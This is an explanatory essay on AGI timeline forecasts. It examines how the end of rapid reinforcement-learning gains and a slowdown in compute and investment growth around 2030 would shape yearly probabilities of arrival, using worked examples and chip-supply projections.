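# AI Arrival by 2030 or Much Later: How Forecasts Depend on Reinforcement Learning Gains and Compute Growth

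## What the forecast claims and the ideas it rests on

Many forecasters think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, has a good chance of arriving by about 2030. If it has not arrived by then, they think the chance in each later year will be lower, and the wait could last decades. Benjamin Todd makes this case in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He argues that AI companies cannot keep adding computing power and researchers at today's pace much beyond 2030, so by then either AI will be good enough to sustain its own progress or progress will slow.

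Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a forecaster puts 10% of the total probability on each of the next four years and spreads the other 60% evenly over the following thirty. The yearly probability, meaning the share of the total that falls in a given year, drops from 10% to 2% in year five. The conditional yearly chance, meaning the chance that AGI arrives in a year if it has not come earlier, rises from 10% to 14% over the first four years, because ten points is a growing share of the remaining probability, and then drops to about 3%. A forecast with high probability in the early years and a long, thin tail is called a front-loaded distribution.

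Forecasters who think AGI is more likely to arrive in the next five years than in the five after them point to the inputs to AI progress, which are growing unusually fast and probably cannot do so for long. Someone with no idea when AGI would come might treat the two periods as about equally likely.

### What goes into a better model

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed a neural network trillions of pieces of text and adjust its internal numbers (parameters) so that it gets better at predicting words. Training is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. By May 2025 the largest runs had passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Josh You's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Training compute has grown more than fourfold a year in the deep learning era. Each tenfold increase,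 or order of magnitude (OOM), has brought a fairly steady gain on many tests.

Better algorithms add to this. By Todd's figures, the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen tenfold every two years, so algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. With training compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute grows about twelvefold, a little over one order of magnitude.

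After pretraining, developers now put models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They repeatedly give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics puzzles. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer each time. If the answer is right, the training adjusts the model's parameters to make that kind of reasoning more likely. Before 2023 this did not seem to work, because models made so many mistakes that they seldom reached a right answer, which left the training little to reinforce.

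OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first big success. It scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, about the same as people with doctorates in the relevant field. In 2023, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1's gain over its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, came from the new method and not from a lot more training compute.

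### Reinforcement learning started from almost nothing

The forecast has two premises. One is that reinforcement learning (RL) has had a period of very fast growth that it cannot repeat.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending $1 million on the RL stage instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", when a powerful method was still early on its scaling curve. Josh You, who quotes him, gathered the figures he could find. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model about as good as o1, used roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP for RL, a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was less than 0.01%. OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and was trained with ten times as much RL compute.

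This growth added very little to total training compute, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explained why in *How well does RL scale?* (2025). His examples fit a formula in which a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r), where r is the initial ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute.

| RL compute relative to pretraining, before | After a tenfold increase | Whole training bill grows by |
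| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 1.09× |
| 10% | equal | 1.8× |
| equal | 10 times | 5.5× |
| 10 times | 100 times | 9.2× |

RL makes up a negligible share of a lab's training cost in the top row and nearly all of it in the bottom row, where RL can grow only as fast as the total. The forecast was that labs would reach that point soon. With RL compute growing tenfold every four months and total training compute growing fourfold a year, a hundredfold gap closes in about ten months.

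He seems to have been roughly right. Todd wrote in October 2026 that RL now makes up the majority of training compute, up from a tiny fraction in 2024. Labs publish little about the split, so the date is approximate. One of the few public hints is a chart xAI showed in July 2025, in which Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

### Spending cannot keep multiplying

The other premise concerns total training compute, which grows fourfold a year. Todd breaks this growth into a 2.5-fold rise in spending, a 1.3-fold gain from faster chips and another 1.3-fold gain from fitting the chips better to AI work. Without the rise in spending, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year; Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), estimates 1.4-fold. Such a change would be a compute slowdown, a lasting fall in the yearly growth rate, though the amount of compute would still be rising.

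Part of the recent growth also comes from labs using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A lab's share of the world's chips has a ceiling, as does RL's share of a training budget, and once the leading labs near it they can grow only as fast as the industry supplies them. AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The same article estimated that fourfold annual growth from there would require companies to more than double that spending every year. Growth in chip sales has also slowed since a surge in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 put growth in the computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

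You does not expect progress to stop if spending stays flat. Companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could still train new models. But algorithmic progress would probably suffer too, since researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. Todd adds that the research workforce cannot keep doubling every one to three years without running out of talented people.

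The spending premise has an exception. If AI earns trillions of dollars, companies can afford far larger data centres, and if AI does much of the research itself, a shortage of researchers matters less. In either case, very capable AI would more or less have arrived. The forecast therefore expects a slowdown only if such AI has not arrived, which is why it predicts arrival either by 2030 or much later.

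The two premises can be true or false independently, but the spending premise matters more once RL takes up most of the compute budget. When RL used a tiny share of compute, labs could multiply that share even in a year when total compute barely grew, which they can no longer do.

### Three ways the runway can end

The RL runway is the period during which reinforcement learning can keep producing faster gains than growth in total training compute alone would allow. People who expect the runway to end may have quite different events in mind.

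The mildest possibility is the event in the table, in which RL takes up most of the training budget. RL compute then keeps growing, but only as fast as the total training budget. Models might even keep improving quickly afterwards if most of their progress had come from better data and algorithms rather than compute.

A more serious possibility is that returns flatten, so that extra RL compute buys little even for a lab that can afford it. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that performance follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) follows them with a version of the curve that is easy to read:

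$$R(C) = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\sigma\big(\gamma(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{mid}})\big)$$

Here R is the score after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, γ sets how steeply it rises, and C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Khatri and colleagues found that different training methods lead to different ceilings, though many popular adjustments barely change the ceiling and mainly affect how fast a model approaches it. The 2026 paper adds that the ceiling depends on pretraining. Across ten runs with very small models (20 million parameters), the estimated ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and was higher for better-pretrained models. The experiment can't show whether large models behave the same way, but if they do, more pretraining can leave more room for gains from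 RL.

Returns can also be poor well before the curve flattens. Ord read OpenAI's charts as showing that performance rises in a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute. On such a line, every tenfold increase in compute produces the same gain, so each further gain of that size takes ten times as much compute as the last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord. It accepts much of his account but argues that the data are limited, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and that better algorithms and tasks have probably made the line steeper since.

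Finally, developers may run short of suitable tasks. RLVR needs problems that are varied, hard enough to teach the model something, and checkable by machine. *RLVE* (2025) gives a small-scale example. It started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised the model's average score by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on new tasks that adapted their difficulty to the model raised it by 3.37 points. The model had run out of useful problems, and it improved again once more were built. This may be much harder to do for work such as business strategy, where no program can mark the answer.

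### How the argument developed

The best-known early statement of the forecast is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. An addendum to its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, is headed "It's this decade or bust". Aschenbrenner once thought it unreasonable to favour the present decade, because nobody knows what AGI will take and a forecaster should therefore spread the probability over a long period. He changed his mind because the uncertainty is over how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI needs, and the industry does not pass through those at a steady speed.

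He expected about five of them in the four years to the end of 2027 and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer chip improvement, gave 1 to 1.5 a decade at its best. Most of the speed came from gains that companies can make only once. Spending on a single model had started near $1 million and could perhaps reach $1 trillion for a cluster, but after that it could grow little faster than the economy, at about 2% a year. Chip designers can specialise chips for AI only so far, and most talented scientists and engineers would already be working in the field. He said he was least sure about algorithms. He expected a "slow slog" after the early 2030s.

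Aschenbrenner's argument rests on compute in the broad sense, meaning spending, chips and algorithms, and reinforcement learning (RL) plays little part in it. He guessed that a small amount of RL might teach models to correct their own errors, and he listed RL among possible ways around the shortage of internet text.

RL became part of the argument after o1. Amodei, whom Ord quotes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, said that labs mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and that RL became a new focus in 2024. In 2025 Nesov combined the worry that compute growth would fall sharply after about 2028 with the worry that RLVR might mostly be drawing out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If both were true and AI had not reached the crucial thresholds by then, the wait could be decades.

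Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, gave the claim its most quoted form in a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He too wrote "this decade or bust", then conceded that "lower marginal probability per year" was more accurate and less catchy. In an interview that year, Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, he said that limits on energy, advanced chip capacity and the share of the economy that training can absorb would end fourfold growth in compute by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. He discussed RL in both places, but he attributed the drop in yearly probability to slower compute growth and fewer easy algorithmic gains, as Aschenbrenner did. A forecaster could therefore reject the RL runway argument entirely and still hold a front-loaded forecast.

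### Forecasters date different things

Aschenbrenner's "AGI by 2027" meant AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Todd, who puts the chance of transformative AI within the next few years very roughly at 40%, defines AGI as a system better than people at almost all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Others extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. By Todd's account, the best models in September 2026 managed tasks of over 16 hours at 50% and about three hours at 80%.

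Patel's post shows how far this can mislead. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that the tax milestone roughly matched his own "superhuman coder", which he expected in early 2028, so they nearly agreed on that date. They differed by about four years on learning on the job, because Kokotajlo expected automated coding to speed up AI research enough to solve that problem by the end of 2028.

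## How two slowdowns change the yearly chance of arrival

A forecaster who expects progress to slow still has to say how much less likely that makes arrival in any given year. The easiest way to work it out is Aschenbrenner's, which puts the uncertainty on OOMs of effective compute and lets the dates follow. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will probably need somewhere between one and ten more OOMs, and has no reason to favour any of them. Each OOM then gets an equal share of the probability. If c is that share and g is the number of OOMs the industry gains in year t, the yearly probability is

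$$p_t = c \times g_t$$

If the industry gains orders of magnitude half as fast, the chance of arrival in each year halves, but the total chance stays the same and is spread over twice as many years.

In this formula, the chance of arrival in a given year depends on how fast effective compute is growing, not on how much there is. After a slowdown, labs would have more computing power than ever, but arrival in a given year would be less likely than when they had a tenth as much, because effective compute would be growing more slowly. Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that powerful AI is most likely to arrive when the compute and labour going into AI are growing fastest.

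### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The forecast starts in January 2027 and assigns 8 percentage points of probability to each of the next ten OOMs, 80% in total. The other 20% is not assigned to any dates and covers the possibility that AGI needs more than ten OOMs or something that compute can't supply.

Training compute and better algorithms each add 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the same rates as in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. RL adds another 0.5 OOM a year until its gains run out. If compute growth slows in 2030, that also slows algorithmic progress, and each adds only 0.2 OOM a year from then on.

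Counting RL gains in OOMs is a loose approximation, since the extra gain comes from using compute differently. Aschenbrenner left such gains, which he called "unhobbling", out of his count of OOMs, but he suggested a conversion for one of them. Citing results on the board game Hex, he guessed that letting a model think for 10,000 times as long might help as much as about three more OOMs of pretraining. In the example, three years of runway add half of that, 1.5 OOMs.

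| RL runway | Compute slowdown in 2030 | Yearly probability, 2027–2029 | Yearly probability from 2030 | Total before 2030 | Total reaches 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasts through 2029 | Yes | 12 points | 3.2 points | 36% | mid-2034 |
| Over by January 2027 | Yes | 8 points | 3.2 points | 24% | early 2038 |
| Lasts through 2029 | No | 12 points | 8 points | 36% | late 2031 |
| Over by January 2027 | No | 8 points | 8 points | 24% | spring 2033 |

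In the top row, the industry gains 1.5 OOMs a year for three years, for a total of 4.5 OOMs, or 36 points. From 2030 it gains 0.4 OOM a year, so the remaining 5.5 OOMs take almost fourteen years. Without the compute slowdown, they would take five and a half years.

The runway for RL gains adds 12 percentage points to the probability of arrival before 2030, whether or not compute growth slows afterwards. The compute slowdown doesn't change the total before 2030, but it spreads the remaining probability over more years. When both slowdowns happen at once, their effects multiply. Losing the RL gain cuts the yearly probability by a third, and the compute slowdown cuts what is left by 60%, so the yearly probability falls to about 27% of what it was. If the runway ended two years earlier, at the end of 2027, the yearly probability would fall in two smaller steps, from 12% to 8% in 2028 and then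 to 3.2% in 2030, instead of all at once.

The last column shows that if RL gains end early, the forecast drops by 12 points whether or not compute growth slows. Recovering those points takes a year and a half if compute keeps growing, but almost four years after a slowdown. How long RL gains last therefore matters more to a forecaster who is confident that compute growth will slow.

The size of the slowdown is a reasonable guess. Going from 1.0 OOM a year to 0.4 means that two years' worth of progress takes five years. Todd thinks it could take five to seven if growth in both compute and the research workforce slows dramatically.

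The example also shows how people can agree on the most likely years for AGI to arrive and still disagree on the median date. Aschenbrenner wrote that reasonable people could differ on the median, depending on how hard they think AGI is, but that the single most likely year should fall around the end of this decade. In the top row, the most likely years are 2027 to 2029, but there is a 64% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2030. A more sceptical forecaster might put 4 points on each OOM instead of 8. The most likely years would stay the same, but the chance of arrival before 2030 would be only 18%, and the total would stay below 50% across all ten OOMs.

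### The chance in a year that starts without AGI

Someone in January 2030 who can see that AGI has not arrived needs the conditional yearly chance, which as a formula is

$$h_t = \frac{p_t}{1 - (p_{2027} + \dots + p_{t-1})}$$

The denominator is the probability that AGI has not arrived before year t. In the top row, the probability of arrival before 2029 is 24%, so the conditional chance for 2029 is 12/76, or about 16%. For 2030 it is 3.2/64, or 5%. The conditional chance therefore falls by roughly two-thirds, slightly less than the yearly probability does.

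After 2030, the yearly probability stays at 3.2 percentage points, but the conditional chance rises to 6.7% in 2035 and 10% in 2040.

The yearly probability can also fall while the conditional chance stays flat. Suppose the forecaster replaces the equal shares with a 10% chance that each OOM brings AGI if the earlier ones haven't. At 1.5 OOMs a year, the conditional chance is 14.6% in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The yearly probability still falls from 14.6% to 12.5% and then 10.7%, only because AGI may already have arrived. After the slowdown, the conditional chance is 4.1% every year, while the yearly probability starts at 2.6% and keeps falling.

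A gentle decline in someone's yearly probabilities is therefore not evidence that they expect a slowdown. If the conditional chance of arrival (the chance in a given year if AI has not arrived earlier) stays constant, each year's probability is smaller than the last by exactly that percentage. A constant chance of 10% a year takes the yearly probability from 10 points in the first year to under 5 by the eighth. A fall from 12 points to 3.2 in one year is hard to explain without a slowdown, because a constant conditional chance would have to be 73% a year to produce it.

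Forecasters don't always make clear which measure they mean. Todd writes that the annual probability falls substantially *if* AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived before 2028–2032, which seems to refer to the conditional chance. Patel's "lower marginal probability per year" could refer to either measure. The ambiguity matters little in the top row, where both measures fall sharply, but it matters more for a forecast whose probabilities fall slowly.

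### One peak or two

In the top row, the yearly probability of arrival is high for three years and then low and level for almost fourteen. It has no second peak decades after the late 2020s, though "by 2030 or much later" can suggest one.

Patel described a similar shape when he wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI timelines are "very lognormal". In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time itself has one early peak and a long tail. If the median wait is five years and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 1, the most likely moment of arrival is less than two years away, but there is still a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than eighteen years.

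Two real peaks need a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster can't decide between two accounts. In one, current methods suffice and AGI comes once labs have scaled them up enough. In the other, AGI needs a breakthrough that nobody has made. If the first account has weight w, the overall forecast is a mixture:

$$p_t = w\,p_t^{\text{current methods}} + (1-w)\,p_t^{\text{breakthrough}}$$

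Whether the mixture has a second peak depends on the assumptions about when a breakthrough comes. Suppose a single breakthrough has the same chance of coming each year until someone makes it. Seen from today, the probability that it comes in a particular year is then highest for the first year and declines from there, because each later year counts only if the breakthrough hasn't already come. Adding it to the forecast fattens the tail but doesn't create a second peak.

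A sequence of breakthroughs is different, because the last one is unlikely to come soon. Todd estimates that advances as fundamental as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) or deep learning itself come about every ten years. If AGI needs three more, and they arrive at random at that average rate, the most likely date for the third is twenty years away. If this account gets half the weight, and the other half goes to current methods succeeding, with the probability spread evenly from 2027 through 2032, then the yearly probability of arrival is between 8 and 9 percentage points through 2032. It falls to about half a point in 2033, then rises to a second, much lower peak of about 1.4 points around 2047.

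A forecaster who is vague about the timing in both accounts will also usually end up with one peak. Two bell curves of equal size, each with a standard deviation of six years, merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than twelve years apart. Todd also describes a middle scenario in which progress starts to slow after 2029, but AI is already close enough that labs still automate coding in the early 2030s. Any weight on that scenario helps to fill the gap between the two peaks.

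### When the chance per OOM is unequal

Almost everything so far assumes that each OOM deserves the same chance. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute, and how likely it was that transformative AI would result. He thought the most important disagreement behind people's timelines was whether compute alone could be enough. But he asked only for the total probability, so two people could both answer 80% and divide it very differently across the twelve OOMs.

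The next table uses the same pace as the first case above, in which the runway lasts through 2029 and compute growth slows in 2030. It changes only how the 80 points are spread across the ten OOMs.

| Points on each OOM | Total before 2030 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 on all ten | 36% | 12 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 14 on the first four, 4 on the last six | 58% | 16 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
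| 2 on the first five, 14 on the last five | 9% | 3 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

Someone who thinks AGI is only a few OOMs away gets a steeper drop in the yearly chance of arrival, and would get a drop even if nothing slowed down. At a steady 1.0 OOM a year, the second row gives 14 points a year through 2030 and 4 a year from 2031, because the forecaster thought AGI would most likely arrive within the first four OOMs. If it doesn't, the forecaster has little idea what would work. A front-loaded forecast can therefore come from a belief about how much compute AGI needs, without any view about reinforcement learning or chip supply.

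The bottom row does not follow this pattern. If AGI is probably more than five OOMs away, the industry has not reached the range where AGI is likely when compute growth slows in 2030, and the yearly probability is higher in 2032 than in 2029. The argument for a front-loaded forecast holds only if a good share of the probability lies within the OOMs that labs will cover before the slowdown.

Some published models let the chance vary from the start. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines a distribution over the compute that transformative AI would require with a rate of algorithmic progress. Its method produces an upper bound on the requirement, so the model shifts the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, multiplying distances from that point by 5/7 on a logarithmic scale. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. In the example, this reduction of two OOMs shortens the wait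 by about two years at the pre-2030 pace without RL, or five years after the slowdown.

Equal shares also mean that each OOM that passes without AGI raises the conditional chance for the next one, from 8% at the start to 12.5% at the beginning of 2030 and 29% for the last of the ten. This makes sense if models get visibly closer to the milestone with every OOM, but less sense if five OOMs have passed and the models still can't do some essential thing.

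Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating an unknown chance of success from repeated trials, by contrast lowers the chance after each failure. It starts by treating every possible chance as equally likely, and after n failures it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). If each OOM counts as a trial, the chance is 1 in 12 after ten failures and 1 in 17 after fifteen. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* starts from this rule, identifies severe problems with using it to forecast AGI, and replaces it with a family of rules that allow other starting assumptions. Lowering the chance after each failure would make the tail after 2030 thinner than in the example, because the industry would be gaining OOMs more slowly and each one would carry a smaller chance.

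### If AGI needs a new idea

The deeper objection is that AGI might require something other than more compute. In a comment on Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, a sceptical 2025 post on AI progress, a reader says that arrival is more likely before about 2030 than after it "to the extent that scaling contributes to this probability". If AGI needs a new idea, the forecast depends on how often such ideas come.

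In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander estimated the wait for the next major AI advance using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, so the next advance of that size should take about sixteen. His figures match a formula in which the chance of an advance within t years is t/(a + t), where a is the number of years since the last one. For an advance as big as the transformer, the formula gives a 25% chance of arrival within three years and a 25% chance of a wait longer than 27 years. For one as big as deep learning, the corresponding figures are a little over five years and 48 years.

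Alexander thinks the real wait would be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI will soon be helping them. He also expects little delay after the discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and any lab that wants to bet on a new method now has the computing power to do so.

Lindy's law is weak evidence because it relies on a single past date, and choosing a different date can nearly double the answer. It still shows that "AGI needs a new paradigm" does not by itself mean a wait of decades. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to current methods being enough, spread evenly over the ten OOMs at the first case's pace, and 40% to needing one advance as big as the transformer, which labs can use at once. The total probability of arrival before 2030 is 37%, almost unchanged. The yearly probability falls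 from 11.7 points in 2029 to 4.7 in 2030, a smaller drop than the earlier one from 12 to 3.2, because the chance of a discovery is assumed to depend on time and so doesn't fall when compute growth slows.

That last step is open to dispute. Todd argues that each discovery makes the next one harder, and he expects growth in researchers and compute to slow as well. If he is right, new ideas also come more slowly after 2030, and the drop in the yearly chance of arrival becomes steeper again. But if the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and experiments in a given year, the early 2030s would be an unusually good time to find the missing idea, because there would be more of both than ever before.

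### Why the drop would be gradual

In the example, labs also learn immediately what each new OOM can do. In practice, they need time to work out how to use it. Patel notes that the idea behind o1 looks simple in retrospect, but by his count o1 came out two years after GPT-4's launch.

Suppose half of each year's probability stays in that year, a quarter moves one year later and a quarter moves two years later. In the first case, the yearly probabilities from 2027 to 2032 become 6%, 9%, 12%, 7.6%, 5.4% and 3.2%. The drop now takes three years, and the total before 2030 falls from 36% to 27%, with the other 9 percentage points moving to 2030 and 2031. Todd also expects a gradual decline, because he thinks progress would slow over several years rather than halt.

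## Projections of when compute and investment growth will slow

The worked example above assumed that growth in training compute falls in January 2030 from 0.5 OOM a year to 0.2, or from about 3.2-fold a year to 1.6-fold. Some forecasters estimate when growth will slow from the cost of the next training system, and others from how fast the industry can build data centres or make chips. They project surprisingly similar growth rates for the early 2030s, partly because several of them rely on the same expert.

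### What it costs to stay on trend

Nesov's projection in *Slowdown After 2028* is based on the largest systems used to train a single model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. By 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000 of the faster H100s, and a site in Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 even faster Blackwell chips in 2026. That would increase computing speed about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

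Cheaper computing explains about 1.4-fold of the annual growth in compute. Nesov took this figure from a long-run trend and checked it against prices. An H100 in a finished system cost about $45,000, and a Blackwell chip that does 2.5 times as much computing costs about $55,000. Rising spending explains the rest of the growth. The 2024 systems cost $4–5 billion and the 2026 one $22–28 billion, an increase of 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov called borderline plausible. A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had become much more capable by then.

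If spending stops rising at $140 billion, training systems would get only 1.4 times faster a year. They would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

The trend has roughly held so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. The 2028 price also looks more affordable than it did in 2025. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts combined capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at $777 billion in 2026. But Nesov's single 2030 system would cost about that much, so it still looks unaffordable for any one company.

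A commenter on Nesov's post instead projected growth from the supply of chips, multiplying yearly growth in chip efficiency (1.35-fold), AI chip production (1.65-fold) and the share of those chips used in one training run (1.5-fold) to get about 3.4-fold. The share can't rise past 100%, and production had grown quickly partly because AI was taking up spare factory capacity. Once the share stopped rising and the spare capacity ran out, the commenter expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, or about 1.55-fold together. Nesov's lower figure might be too pessimistic because it holds chip designers' profit margins fixed, and those margins should shrink when demand slows.

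Nesov replied that removing the margins would cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. If the margins shrank early, the extra growth would come before 2030 and make the later slowdown sharper. He did concede that spending could keep growing. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. Similar growth in AI spending, roughly 1.1-fold a year, would also bring his total growth rate to about 1.55-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold rise would arrive earlier, in about 2045.

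### Bigger projects take longer to build

Epoch AI expects investment to slow even if money is available, because investors prefer to scale up in steps and see what each step earns before they pay for the next, and bigger steps require things that take longer to build.

| What a lab needs | Size of investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
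| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. At the time of that estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and its value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, reducing average growth in the value of its compute to about 1.5-fold a year.

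OpenAI's spending on compute has not slowed yet. Epoch AI reported in May that the company's president had testified it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Investors also seem willing to fund the next step before they know what the last one earned. Some companies build very quickly; xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI's estimate is also imprecise, since the same article gives eight months per tenfold increase in one place and a year in others. This evidence does not test the last row of the table, though, because individual labs are only now approaching investments of that size.

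### How many chips the industry can make

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Quarterly sales have grown more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity can't grow faster than sales for long, so its growth should already be slowing towards 2.5-fold a year.

In October 2026, Todd calculated for 80,000 Hours how limits on chip manufacturing could slow the growth of computing power. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Once that share doubles, AI chip output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production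 from 2029, even at full capacity. With chips getting 30% more efficient each year, computing power would then grow by a little over 50% a year, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

This total matches the commenter's, but the commenter had production growing 30% and efficiency 20%, rather than the reverse. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

ASML's chief executive accepts there is a bottleneck, according to IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*, but says AI is pushing the chip industry's growth from about 7% a year to more than 20%. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects ASML to make about 100 EUV machines in 2030, as he told Dwarkesh Patel in the 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Earlier in 2026, Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors inside the machines,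 did not think it needed to make enough mirrors for that many.

Dylan Patel also estimated that the world will add 30 gigawatts (GW) of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029, measured by electricity use. The table adds these to a starting stock of about 30 GW, the figure in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI in Europe. The last column assumes that average computing per watt rises by a third each year, as it did at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025.

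| Year | Added | Total at year end | Growth in power | Growth in computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 30 GW | 60 GW | 2.0× | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 110 GW | 1.8× | 2.4× |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 180 GW | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| 2029 | 95 GW | 275 GW | 1.5× | 2.0× |

In this projection, the growth rate falls every year even though the industry adds more capacity every year. The projected additions may also be too high. In November 2026, Dylan Patel's own firm cut its forecast of spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The firm cited slower growth in new revenue at the leading labs, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 GW of American data centres.

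Europe 2031 reaches a lower figure, with growth in gigawatts falling to 1.25-fold a year by 2031 and a total of about 370 GW. Computing power would still grow about 1.7-fold a year if efficiency keeps improving by a third annually. Europe 2031 derives its 2031 total by extending an AI Futures Project estimate of 300 GW in 2030 with a logistic curve. Logistic curves always flatten, so the last year of the slowdown is partly an assumption.

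Lithography alone would allow slightly more. By 2031 the world should have about 700 EUV machines, and half of their output from 2026 onwards would supply 390 to 430 GW of AI compute. Memory and chip packaging could limit compute sooner. The estimate of 700 machines builds on Dylan Patel's work, and Todd also cites him for the 20% limit, so if Patel is wrong about ASML, most of the lithography forecasts are wrong too.

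The AI Futures Project has a short forecasting record to check. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027. That growth rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then.

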